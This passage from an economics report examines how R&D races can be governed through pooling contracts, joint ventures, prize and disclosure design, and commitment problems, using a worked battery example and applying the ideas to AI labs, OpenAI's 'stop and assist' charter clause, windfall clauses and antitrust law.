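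Erkal and Minehart conclude that a government should encourage late sharing in industries where laggards persist and early sharing where they tend to drop out. Firms consider only their own profits, so they may refuse to share even when sharing would save research costs and give customers a second seller. A rule requiring them to pool their work changes the outcome in exactly those cases, where the leader will resist it.

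### What joint ventures save

Firms can also agree to work together before anyone leads. *R&D cooperation or competition?* (Belleflamme, 2010) lists the usual arguments for this: partners share risks and costs, combine different skills, work at a larger scale and avoid useless duplication. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between a traditional method and a promising new one. With patent protection, the firms duplicate more work on the new method than they would if they chose jointly, unless they are equally good at exploiting it.

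The basic theory of research joint ventures comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In its model, two firms sell the same product and each can do research that lowers its production costs, but there is no race and no single winner. A fraction σ of every improvement leaks to the rival.

In their model, a firm's sales rise by two units for every $3 it cuts from its own unit cost and fall by one unit for every $3 its rival cuts. (The size of these units depends on the scale of demand.) If one firm's research lowers its unit cost by $3 and a share σ of the knowledge leaks, the rival's unit cost falls by 3σ dollars and its sales change by 2σ − 1 units. Research therefore helps the rival when more than half of the knowledge leaks. Firms that decide separately ignore this benefit and do too little research, so a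 joint decision raises the amount they do. When less than half leaks, research hurts the rival, and a joint decision reduces research.

Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992) that firms make less technical progress and charge higher prices when they share all their results but set their research budgets separately than when they share nothing. In most of the cases studied, consumers and firms do best overall when the firms share results and also set budgets together. A rule that forces a leader to publish its results, without settling who pays for the next stage of research, could therefore slow the technology down.

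The best-known test is Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 with about $100 million a year from the US government. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members' research spending with that of other American chip firms, before and after the consortium began. They estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, and interpreted the cut as less duplicated work.

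That is encouraging, but we can't tell from spending alone whether members duplicated less work or put in less effort. Firms also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from the others in ways that affected their budgets. The members joined at the start, when American chip makers as a group were losing ground to Japanese rivals, and no member's lead prompted the pooling. Sematech is therefore better evidence about pooling among firms that fear a common competitor than about whether a firm that has just pulled ahead would share its work with the one behind.

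### Free-riding inside the pool

The main objection to pooling is that partners who share the reward may leave the work to each other. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises the general argument, which the economist Bengt Holmström gave in 1982. If a partner receives half of what the team earns, it won't spend $1 on work that adds $1.80, because its own share is only 90 cents. Holmström showed that when nobody can see individual effort and the partners divide exactly what they earn, there is generally no way of dividing it that produces the right amount of work.

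Research partners are also tempted to wait. In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study partners who all benefit equally as soon as one succeeds, but who each privately bear the burden of their own effort.

Suppose two battery firms have pooled their work and each will receive $6 million when either laboratory finishes. At full pace, a laboratory costs $2 million a year and succeeds at a rate of 1 a year. The discount rate is 10 percent. Let W be what a partner expects from the venture, in millions of dollars, while neither laboratory has succeeded. Success would give the partner 6 − W more than it already expects, so full effort is worth its cost only if W is at most 4.

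If both laboratories worked at full pace, W would be about 4.8, so each partner would do better to slack. If neither worked, W would be zero and each would do better to start. When the partners behave alike, they settle in between, at W = 4. A partner is then indifferent between working and waiting, so it must be able to earn its 10 percent return on $4 million just by waiting for the other, whose effort is u:

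0.1 × 4 = u × (6 − 4)

This gives u = 0.2. Each laboratory works at a fifth of its full pace, and the last step takes two and a half years on average instead of six months. With n partners, a payment of V each, a hazard rate λ and a cost c, the formula is

u = r(λV − c)/(λc(n − 1))

If a third partner joins and also receives $6 million, each partner works at a tenth of full pace, and the average wait rises to 3.3 years.

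Free-riding in this example slows the partners down but doesn't raise their combined spending, which still averages $2 million, the same as if they had worked hard. The delay matters less to a funder who worries about duplicated effort or haste than to one who needs a vaccine quickly. But a pool this slow may also lose to a firm outside it.

Bonatti and Hörner's partners also don't know whether the project is possible, and every month without success makes them more pessimistic. In the example, a partner who counts only its own $6 million finds the work worthwhile only while the chance that the project is possible is above a third. Because success pays both partners, they should work at full pace until that chance falls to a sixth. Instead they slow down as it approaches a third and never quite stop.

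### Unequal shares, deadlines and monitoring

Paying the partners unequally can solve this problem. In *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, Wu (2023) considers firms that divide a fixed capacity between an uncertain research project and ordinary business. If one firm's breakthrough benefits the others, every firm waits for someone else to succeed and the group gives up too early. Firms continue a hopeless project for too long if a breakthrough would hurt the others, because each fears that another will succeed.

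The two errors cancel when the loser ends up exactly as well off as if it had gone back to its ordinary business. Suppose each of two firms earns $1 million a year from its ordinary business, and the new technology would replace that business and earn $10 million a year in total. The loser should then get $1 million a year and the winner $9 million, which gives the loser less than an equal split would but more than winner-takes-all. The contract works even if the firms can't see each other's effort. Holmström's result doesn't apply because the firms can tell which laboratory made a breakthrough, whereas they couldn't tell from a team's total earnings who had earned them.

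Wu's rule gives the laggard much less than the 6 to 4 split in the two-step race, because it is meant to prevent a different problem. Wu's firms can't speed up by spending more or taking less care, so a large reward for the winner can't make them rush. In a race where firms can hire night shifts or skip fire tests, the same reward would tempt them to do so, and for some technologies no split will make partners both work hard and take care. Wu's contract also fails if one partner is much better at research, since a bonus that suits the better one gives the other the wrong incentive.

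Deadlines make waiting less attractive. If the two battery firms agree to close the venture after ten months, W starts below 4, so both laboratories work at full pace from the first day. They have an 81 percent chance of finishing within the ten months, compared with 28 percent without a deadline. The firms gain nothing, since about a fifth of the time they would abandon a battery they know they can build. The public gains if it badly wants the battery soon. But after ten months, the partners would rather extend the venture than close it, and if they expect an extension, they slow down from the start. The deadline therefore works only if someone else can enforce it or the partners can bind themselves to it.

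Partners work less when they can monitor each other's effort than when they can't, as Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) explain in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*. If one partner visibly slacks off, the others conclude that the group has not yet tried very hard. The lack of success then discourages them less, so they work harder, which benefits the slacker. If the slacking is hidden, the others grow pessimistic as quickly as they would have without it, and the slacker gets no extra effort from them.

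Partners who see each other's effort could still punish a slacker by cutting back themselves. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady found that partners can reach full efficiency when results arrive partly as a continuous, noisy stream. According to Wu, this remedy fails when the only news is a single decisive breakthrough. Wu shows that monitoring can still restore efficiency if a contract pays each partner according to its effort at the moment of the breakthrough. The contract requires no record of earlier effort, so an auditor could collect all the necessary information by counting the staff at work in the laboratory on the day of success.

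A pool also works better when the partners are good at different things. In *Patents, imitation and licensing in an asymmetric dynamic R&D race*, Fershtman and Markovich (2009) simulated a race between two firms that could freely copy each other's intermediate results. Equally skilled firms waited for each other, and progress was slow. When one firm was much better at the early steps and the other at the late ones, each concentrated on its strength, and both firms and consumers could do better than under strong patents. In pharmaceuticals, for example, small firms tend to be better at discovering drugs and large ones at later development.

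This seems to conflict with *Collaborating* (Hörner and Bonatti, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, which found that differences between partners lengthen a project but dividing the work into a sequence shortens it. The conflict disappears if the kind of difference matters. A partner who is worse at everything has a good excuse to wait for the others, which a partner who is better at the next step lacks. A laggard that is slower at every step may therefore add little to a pool unless the contract assigns it its own work.

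### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

The closest thing to a real rule of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI writes that it is concerned about late work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) becoming a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it.

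In a battery race, pooling work would mean that the laggard promises to close its own programme and send its engineers to the leader. This goes further than licensing, because the laggard gives up its separate attempt. In principle, it could remove duplicated effort at the most dangerous stage and let the leader slow down without fear of being overtaken.

OpenAI's charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It doesn't say who estimates the chance, or who decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help. It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which would have to settle what OpenAI hands over, who pays for it, who owns the result, and whether OpenAI may compete again if the other project becomes careless.

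Suppose a rival announces a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that the true figure is 40 percent, that the rival's safety work is poor, or that OpenAI itself is closer. Any of these replies would let it keep racing, and outsiders have no agreed way to refute them. Nor do they have an agreed way to show that a rival has already met the condition. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) remarks that worries about the condition being changed are secondary when it isn't clearly defined.

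The effect on the early race is also uncertain. If every company made this promise, the first to get close would have its rivals stop competing and start helping. That would make the lead more valuable and give companies a reason to hurry at the start. The safety condition would discourage haste, since a reckless leader would get no help, but how much depends on whether companies believe somebody will check.

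The clause has survived a change in OpenAI's legal form, but its legal force is weak. In October 2025 the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original restructuring plan, says it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

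OpenAI's nonprofit parent has some power to enforce the spirit of the charter because it can halt a model's release on safety grounds. It also owns about 26 percent of the company and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Standing aside for a rival would put much of this financial interest at risk.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles. As a news report carried by index.vn points out, they don't mention stepping aside for another project, and they put more weight on staying competitive. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise by then. But given its omission from the new principles, a rival deciding how fast to move would be unwise to count on it.

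### Sharing only the winnings

Firms that won't share knowledge or laboratories may still agree to divide the prize. In a *windfall clause*, AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams trade safety for speed.

Enmity, e, runs from 0 (a firm doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Let d be how bad it is, on the same scale, for the prize to go to charity. If the winner donates a share τ, firms behave as if enmity were

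e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the earlier example, where a firm gains $100 million from success, gets nothing for coming second and loses $100 million in a disaster, e is 0.5. If firms get no satisfaction from the donation, d is 0.5 too. If the winner must donate half the prize, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The table shows the result when the leader is ahead by 0.3.

| | No pledge | Winner donates half |
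|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leader avoids a disaster | 60% | 90% |
| Leader expects | $20 million | $35 million |
| Runner-up expects | −$40 million | −$10 million |

The leader is better off even after giving away half its prize, because the runner-up has less to gain by cutting corners and the leader can be more careful. Bova and colleagues find that firms benefit from pooling their work in a wide range of cases, and benefit most when the race is most dangerous.

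These gains come entirely from the firms' fear of a disaster. If a firm lost only its prize in a disaster, a selfish firm would have e and d equal to 1. The formula then gives an effective enmity of 1 whatever the pledge, because the donation shrinks the reward for winning and the loss from a disaster in the same proportion. Firms would be just as careless, and the winner would be poorer. A windfall clause therefore works only if firms care where the money goes or would themselves lose more than the prize in a disaster.

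A firm's willingness to sign a pledge also depends on when it is asked. With a lead of 0.4, the leader would already avoid a disaster 80 percent of the time and expect $60 million. A pledge to donate half would remove the risk but leave it with $50 million, so it would refuse to sign at that point. Bova and colleagues find that firms rarely want to back out once they know who is ahead, and that those that do are leaders with a comfortable advantage. They suggest a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up profits alone. They also acknowledge that a company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to collect it.

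Paying the runner-up would be cheaper for the firms than paying a charity. In the example with a lead of 0.3, promising the runner-up $25 million would be enough to make the leader take every precaution, and the leader would keep $75 million. But as in joint ventures, a firm that gets paid for losing has less reason to do any work, and others may enter the race just to collect the payment. A donation to charity would not attract such entrants. Sharing the winnings can reduce haste but, like a donation, it doesn't stop the firms from repeating each other's research.

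### What antitrust law allows

Rivals that want to pool their work also have to consider competition law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

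Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes ways AI companies might cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, pooling computing power, and pausing development when a model fails a safety test. Agreements to share research are generally easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements to stop work. A joint pause may be the most useful of these measures, but a court could see it as a plan to limit output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act.

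OpenAI's clause commits it both to stop competing with the leader and to start assisting it. A company can stop competing without making an agreement with anyone. But assisting the leader presumably requires the leader's consent, and the two companies then have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market. Felstead notes that this could break the law, depending on the details.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and partners who lose a case may owe only the actual damage instead of three times as much. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. So while it would cover much of a deal between two battery firms to share an electrolyte, it would cover very little of a deal in which the lagging firm agrees to close.

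Legal uncertainty may deter firms even from collaborations that courts would allow. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some safe ways to collaborate. When OpenAI and its rival Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

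Felstead proposes new guidelines and an amendment that would let companies restrict output to reduce a specific danger, through a public, temporary and reviewable process. In the meantime, companies can ask the Department of Justice for its opinion on a particular plan. A contract signed before anyone leads would leave time to get that opinion, but a leader and a laggard that started negotiating two years from the finish would both still be racing while they waited for it.

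## What if nobody can see who is ahead?

In the battery race, the guarantee and the pooling contract both take effect when one firm finds the electrolyte, but at first only that firm knows it has. Whether the firm tells the truth depends on what would happen under the rule once it reported the discovery.

### Hiding a lead, faking one, or chasing the milestone

Under promised pooling, the leader gets $6 million and the laggard gets $4 million. But a firm that finds the electrolyte could keep the discovery secret while its rival keeps searching. As before, either firm is equally likely to succeed next, and each spends $1 million on average until then. If the hidden leader succeeds, it has a finished battery and collects $12 million, as long as nobody can prove it broke the contract. If the rival finds the electrolyte and announces it, the hidden leader still gets the laggard's $4 million.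 Secrecy is therefore worth (12 + 4)/2 − 1 = $7 million, which is $1 million more than disclosure.

The guarantee gives a real leader a reason to announce its discovery at once, but it also tempts a firm that has discovered nothing to claim a discovery. If the agency believed a false claim and closed the rival's laboratory, the firm could complete both steps alone for $4 million and keep $8 million, twice what an honest firm expects at the start. Pooling offers some protection against false claims, because the rival's laboratory has to build on the claimed electrolyte and would soon find out that it doesn't work.

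A firm can also reach the milestone honestly but in a way that makes the goal harder to reach. For example, a second kind of electrolyte might take half as long to find but double the time needed for manufacturing. With no rule, a firm that chose this electrolyte while its rival looked for the better one would expect about $2.8 million instead of $3.5 million. With the guarantee, it would expect $4.7 million instead of $4 million, because the rival could no longer overtake it during the slow second step. Both firms would choose the inferior electrolyte, and the battery would take 2.25 years on average instead of 1.5.

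### When firms lose heart

Sometimes a rule-maker does better by not announcing leads. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies a race in which nobody knows whether success is possible. Firms become more pessimistic with every failure they have or hear about. The rule-maker has a fixed prize and decides how to divide it among successful firms and what to tell all the firms during the race. It aims to maximize the chance of at least one success and ignores what the firms spend.

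A small example shows how this works. Its numbers come from a laboratory test in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017). Two firms can make up to two attempts each, at $6 an attempt, to win a $40 prize. There is an 80 percent chance that the innovation is possible, and if it is, each attempt succeeds 75 percent of the time. Both firms make a first attempt under every rule. The table shows what a firm that has failed once expects to win from a second attempt, assuming its rival also tries again after failing.

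| Rule | What the firm knows | Expected winnings | Tries again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-takes-all | Both failed | $3.75 | No |
| Public, winner-takes-all | Its rival succeeded | $0 | No |
| Public, equal shares | Both failed | $3.75 | No |
| Public, equal shares | Its rival succeeded | $15 | Yes |
| Hidden, winner-takes-all | Only its own failure | $2.34 | No |
| Hidden, equal shares | Only its own failure | $7.97 | Yes |

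After two public failures, the chance that the innovation is possible falls from 80 to 20 percent, and neither firm finds another attempt worth $6. Sharing the prize doesn't help here, because it only gets the laggard to try after its rival has succeeded, when a second success just duplicates the first. Sharing can also weaken the incentive to make the first attempt, so winner-takes-all is the best of the public rules.

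Hiding the results while keeping winner-takes-all is even worse. A firm that knows only of its own failure estimates a 50 percent chance that the innovation is possible. But it can win only if its rival failed too, and in that case the chance is 20 percent.

Hiding the results works if the firms also share the prize. After a firm fails, there is a 37.5 percent chance that its rival has already succeeded. If so, the innovation must be possible, and the firm can still earn $20 by succeeding too. This adds $5.63 to its expected winnings, enough to make it try again. The extra attempt doesn't help the rule-maker if the rival has succeeded, but the firm also tries again when both have failed, which raises the chance of innovation from 75 to about 80 percent.

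Halac and colleagues extend this to firms that work continuously. Let λ be a firm's hazard rate if success is possible, c its cost per year and w the prize. In a public winner-takes-all race, each firm works until the chance that success is possible falls to c/(λw). No other public rule can keep a firm working beyond that point, because no firm can win more than the whole prize. With two firms, the hidden race with equal shares does better exactly when

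λw/2 > c

This means a firm would keep working for half the prize if it knew its rival had already succeeded. With N firms, the same condition is necessary but may not be sufficient, while λw/N ≥ c is sufficient.

The electrolyte search could be a race of its own, with a $12 million prize, a hazard rate of 1, costs of $2 million a year and an even chance that a suitable electrolyte exists. The condition holds easily, since 6 is greater than 2. In the public winner-takes-all race, the firms give up after nearly ten months, and the chance of success is 40 percent. In the hidden race with equal shares, they continue for about thirteen months, and the chance of success is 44 percent.

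The firms' expected spending also rises, from $2.4 million to $3.5 million, partly because one may keep searching after the other has succeeded. A funder who counts this cost should choose the hidden race only if the electrolyte is worth more than about $25 million, roughly twice the prize. Halac and colleagues find that secrecy can suit a planner who counts the firms' costs if the innovation is worth much more than the available prize.

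With many firms, a compromise works best. If ten firms took part in this search, the funder should stay silent until six had succeeded and then announce that they have. A seventh success would earn less than it cost, so everyone would stop. This is the best rule among those that never pay a later success more than an earlier one.

Secrecy helps in this model only because the firms doubt that success is possible. If they were certain that it was possible, a public winner-takes-all contest would be best. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) studies a two-stage bidding contest in which the players have no such doubts. In theory, total bids equal the value of the prize on average, whatever the players learn between stages. The researchers compared four feedback policies in an experiment and detected no difference in total bids.

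### A test with poker chips

Deck and Kimbrough ran their test with 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage. To attempt the innovation, a participant gave up $6 and drew a chip from a bag of 20, where a green chip meant success. There was a 20 percent chance that every chip was black. Otherwise, the share of green chips was 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, depending on the task. The participants said in advance what they would do under each of the four rules, and one randomly chosen task determined their pay.

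When 75 percent of the chips were green, combining hidden results with equal shares worked as predicted. Under this combination, participants who had failed chose a second draw about 60 percentage points more often than after two public failures under winner-takes-all, and 16 points more often than under hidden winner-takes-all. Combining public results with equal shares produced the expected waste, since participants drew again 59 points more often after a rival's success than after two failures.

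Other results did not fit the theory. With 25 percent green chips, the theory predicted a 55 percent chance of innovation under public winner-takes-all and 35 percent under hidden equal shares, but second attempts were about equally common under both rules. It also predicted that nobody would try again under hidden winner-takes-all, but many did. With 75 percent green chips, they tried again about 43 percentage points more often than after two public failures. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hiding results and sharing the prize works well in more cases than the theory predicts.

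That may be too optimistic for firms. The participants who tried again under hidden winner-takes-all paid $6 for expected winnings of $2.34, a mistake that a firm that calculates its expected return might not make. The experiment also presented the rules in a fixed order, with hidden equal shares first. Participants could go back and change their answers, but the order may still have affected the results.

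### Choosing what to announce and when

A rule-maker can also hide progress for a while and then reveal it. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies this in a two-step race whose first step may be impossible. News that one firm has completed that step encourages the other by showing that the step is possible, but also discourages it by showing that it is behind.

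They compare two simple designs with the same expected budget. A public leaderboard announces every breakthrough, and its final prize is large enough to keep the laggard working. A grand-prize design offers a single prize and announces nothing until somebody wins it. Firms give up sooner with the leaderboard because each can see that the other hasn't had a breakthrough either, so the project is less likely to succeed. But when it does succeed, it takes less time on average. With the grand prize, one firm may quit without knowing that the other has already shown that the first step is possible.

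A *silent period* combines some advantages of the leaderboard and the grand prize. The rule-maker announces nothing until a fixed date, then reveals any breakthrough and pays a milestone award for it, which the firms split if both have succeeded. If neither has succeeded, both quit. This design beats the leaderboard, and it beats the grand prize when the first step is doubtful enough and the second takes much longer.

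Netflix ran a contest with some of these features, offering $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in its film recommendations, along with annual progress prizes. The contest had a public leaderboard, but Bimpikis and colleagues report that most teams posted their progress close to the annual deadline, which in practice created a silent period.

If only the firm can see its own breakthrough, the milestone award must make disclosure worthwhile. In the battery race, $6 million is the smallest final prize that keeps a laggard working. With that prize, a leader expects $3 million if it reveals its electrolyte, and $4 million if it says nothing and the discouraged rival quits. By the formula of Bimpikis and colleagues, an award of $1 million is always enough to make the leader report. If there is an even chance that the rival has the electrolyte too, secrecy is less valuable and $0.67 million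 is enough.

*Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023) looks for the rule that produces the most effort from a fixed prize when success is known to be possible. Firms in such a contest lose heart because they suspect that rivals have already succeeded and will take most of the prize. One solution is to run the contest in cycles. If any firms have succeeded by the end of a cycle, they share the prize equally; otherwise, the rule-maker announces that none has succeeded and starts a new cycle.

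With ten firms and the battery race's figures, a cycle could last about eleven months. By then, a success would earn a sixth of the $12 million prize on average, which just covers the $2 million cost of a year's search. Ely and colleagues also describe a "second chance" contest, in which a set number of successes starts a countdown for everyone else. This contest produces the same effort in the shortest possible time. But both designs keep firms working after the first success, so a funder who needs only one electrolyte would pay for duplicated effort.

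*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026), a follow-up that allows for fewer firms and diminishing returns, finds that the rule-maker should at first withhold all results, even from the firm that produced them, and later tell firms about their successes immediately. An early success gives a firm a better chance of the prize. Withholding results is possible only if the rule-maker can judge success better than the firms can. Netflix could because it tested entries on data it kept to itself, which also made it harder for teams to aim at the test instead of the goal.

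### When a firm reveals a breakthrough unprompted

A leader needs no reward for disclosing its progress if the news will make its rival quit, as it would in the battery race if the prize were smaller. Bimpikis and colleagues find the same near the end of a contest, when everybody knows that the goal is achievable and a laggard has little chance of catching up.

The timing of disclosure matters when disclosure helps the rival. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that don't know whether the first of two steps is possible. The first to disclose a solution earns a reward, but both firms can then use the solution to work on the second step. If both have already found it, they split the reward.

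In equilibrium, a firm discloses an early breakthrough and hides a late one. Early on, its rival will keep searching for some time and may well find the solution too, so the firm claims the reward while it can. Later, the rival is close to giving up. Disclosing the breakthrough would bring the rival back into the race, whereas staying silent may leave the firm with both rewards.

In one of Song and Zhao's numerical examples, converted into dollars, the reward is $10 million for the first step and $2 million for the second, and research costs $8 million a year. A firm discloses a breakthrough made in the first five weeks and hides one made in the next ten. If it has no breakthrough by then, it quits. By their formula, doubling the first reward would cut the period of secrecy from ten weeks to five. A higher reward alone doesn't end the secrecy, because a firm can still claim it after its rival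 has quit. The silent-period design avoids this problem because its milestone award expires on a fixed date.

Secrecy can even make two firms less likely to succeed than one. In the same example, a lone firm has a 40 percent chance of completing the first step, but the chance that at least one of two competing firms completes it is only 36 percent, because each quits early for fear that the other has already succeeded. Song and Zhao find that one firm does better than two when half the combined rewards, multiplied by the hazard rate of the first step, is less than the yearly cost of research. Halac and colleagues use essentially the same test to decide whether to hide results.

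AI companies face a related choice when they find that a model is dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped others fix the software, but rivals also learned from it how capable the model was. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models this tradeoff and finds that companies with a valuable lead stay silent more often, because they lose more if a rival speeds up.

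In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones, and 61 percent of warnings cause a rival to speed up. When laboratories can report confidentially to the people who can fix the problem, the shares that report rise to 31 and 33 percent, and only 8 percent of the remaining public warnings cause a rival to speed up.

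### Making a lead verifiable

A rule that depends on a lead needs a milestone that an outsider can check. Halac and colleagues find that their hidden contest still works when only the firm sees its own success, provided the firm can prove it. But proof may give away the discovery, since a firm can hardly show a rival that an electrolyte works without revealing what it is. An independent auditor could test the electrolyte in confidence and check that it is suitable for manufacturing. This can keep the recipe secret, but the laggard will know that it is behind once the funder closes its laboratory or calls for pooling.

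An auditor can detect false claims by testing what a firm submits, but hidden discoveries are harder to find. Under the pooling contract, a firm gains $1 million more by hiding a discovery than by disclosing it. If inspections had an even chance of exposing a hidden discovery, a fine above $2 million would deter the firm from hiding it.

Without inspections, the contract would have to raise the leader's share from $6 million to about $6.7 million, leaving the laggard $3.3 million, to make disclosure worth as much as secrecy. The lead would then be worth $3.3 million instead of $2 million. Each unit of extra speed in the opening race would gain a firm $1.3 million, compared with $1 million under inspections and $2 million with no rule.

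## Can funders and governments keep such a promise?

Suppose an auditor confirms that one battery firm has the electrolyte, and the agency must now close the other firm's laboratory, as it promised. Keeping the promise can no longer affect how hard the firms searched, so the agency may prefer to keep the laggard open as insurance, or to pay the leader less than it offered.

### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

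Kydland and Prescott gave the standard account of this problem, known as *time inconsistency*, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The plan that is best at the start stops being best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A rule is *time-consistent* if its maker would still want to carry it out at every later point.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people do build, it would rather pay for dams than let the houses flood. People know this, so they build, and the government builds the dams. Announcing that there will be no dams doesn't stop people from building, because nobody believes it, but a law against building on the plain would.

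The government in this example is neither shortsighted nor dishonest. In a simplified form of the argument, let x be what people do early on, p the later policy and S the benefit to society. A government that waits until x has happened chooses p so that

∂S/∂p = 0

A government that can bind itself at the start also counts the effect of its promise on x:

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0

The two choices agree only if the promise doesn't change early behaviour, or if the change doesn't matter.

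The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may direct policymakers to act differently in different circumstances, provided it fixes the responses beforehand. A history-dependent rule for a race does this. The difficulty is carrying out the response when the time comes.

### What happens when firms expect a change of mind

In the original battery race, firms work at a fixed speed whatever the agency promises, so an agency that wanted the guarantee at the start still wants it later. The conflict appears once the promise affects what firms do. Suppose each firm must first build a $3.75 million laboratory, and each year of delay costs the public $10 million. With no rule, two competing firms would each expect $3.5 million from the race, so only one would build. The guarantee raises this to $4 million each, so both build.

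Then one of them finds the electrolyte. As before, letting the laggard continue costs $1 million more but brings the battery three months sooner, which is now worth $2.5 million. Breaking the promise therefore leaves society $1.5 million better off.

Firms that foresee this behave as if the rule did not exist. They again expect $3.5 million each, only one builds a laboratory, and the battery takes two years instead of eighteen months. Laboratories, research and delay then cost $27.75 million in total, compared with $26.5 million if the agency could bind itself.

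A funder can also break its promise by cutting the prize. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse it a patent, though few people would recommend this because it would discourage the next inventor. In the battery race, a leader working alone expects to spend $2 million on the last step, so it would continue for any prize above that. If the agency were free to cut the $12 million prize then, it could get the battery for about a sixth of what it promised. But a firm that expected the cut would gain nothing by leading, so it would not look for an electrolyte in the first place.

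Costs are highest when firms believe the promise and the agency then breaks it. The table shows this for the earlier version of the race, in which firms had no laboratories to build and the guarantee led both to pay for double speed on the first step.

| Do firms believe the guarantee? | Does the agency keep it? | Average profit per firm | Total research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $3.5 million | $5 million |
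| Yes | Yes | $3.25 million | $5.5 million |
| Yes | No | $2.75 million | $6.5 million |

In the last row, the firms bear the costs of both a hurried opening and the duplicated effort that the guarantee was supposed to remove. Earlier results that assume full commitment leave out this possibility. One example is Hopenhayn and Mitchell's result that the rule-maker has to accept a near-monopoly.

### Rescuing a project that should have stopped

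Funders also find it hard to abandon a failing project. The economist János Kornai said that organisations have a *soft budget constraint* when they expect someone to cover their losses. In 1995 Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained why a funder that cares only about its own return might still keep paying.

Suppose a quick project needs one grant of $10 million and returns $15 million. A slow project returns nothing after the first grant, but returns $14 million if it gets a second $10 million grant. The funder can't tell them apart at the start, but the people running them can. Those people benefit if their project finishes and lose if it stops halfway.

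1. Over its whole life, a slow project costs $20 million and returns $14 million, so the funder would not knowingly start one.
2. After the first grant, however, that $10 million is gone whatever happens. Another $10 million now brings in $14 million, so the funder pays.
3. The people running slow projects expect the second grant, so they apply.
4. If half the applicants are slow, the funder loses $0.5 million on the average project and may stop funding the quick ones too.

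If the funder could commit to a single grant, people with slow projects would not apply, and the funder would earn $5 million on each quick project.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that spreading the money among several funders can make the threat to stop believable. If the original funder has only $10 million, someone else must provide the second $10 million grant and will want it back out of the $14 million return. The original funder then keeps at most $4 million, so it has less reason to supervise the project closely, which lowers the return. If the return fell to $9 million, nobody would provide the second grant.

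The temptation to rescue a lagging firm is stronger in a race, because that firm is also a backup if the leader fails. A firm that expects a rescue has less to fear from falling behind and less reason to admit that its approach isn't working.

### When another funder pays

A funder's promise to drop the laggard can also be worthless if another funder supports the laggard instead, because the leader then faces the same rival as before.

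Suppose two governments each back one battery firm and care only about their own firm's profit. Each decides at the start whether to drop its firm if the firm falls behind. The table shows the expected profit of a government's own firm, excluding laboratory costs.

| This government's policy | The other drops its laggard | The other keeps funding its laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Drop its own laggard | $4 million | $2.75 million |
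| Keep funding its own laggard | $4.75 million | $3.5 million |

Each government does better by continuing to fund its own firm, whatever the other does. Both therefore keep funding, and each firm expects $3.5 million instead of the $4 million it would expect if both governments kept to the rule. A government that adopts the rule alone does worst, because its firm gets nothing when it is behind and still has a competitor when it is ahead.

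The governments could solve this problem with a treaty if each could see which firms the other was funding. Private investors create the same problem within a single country, because an agency that supplies only part of a lagging firm's money can't shut the firm down by withdrawing it. A regulator whose permission every firm needs is in a stronger position, at least within its own country.

### Rules that leave nothing to revise

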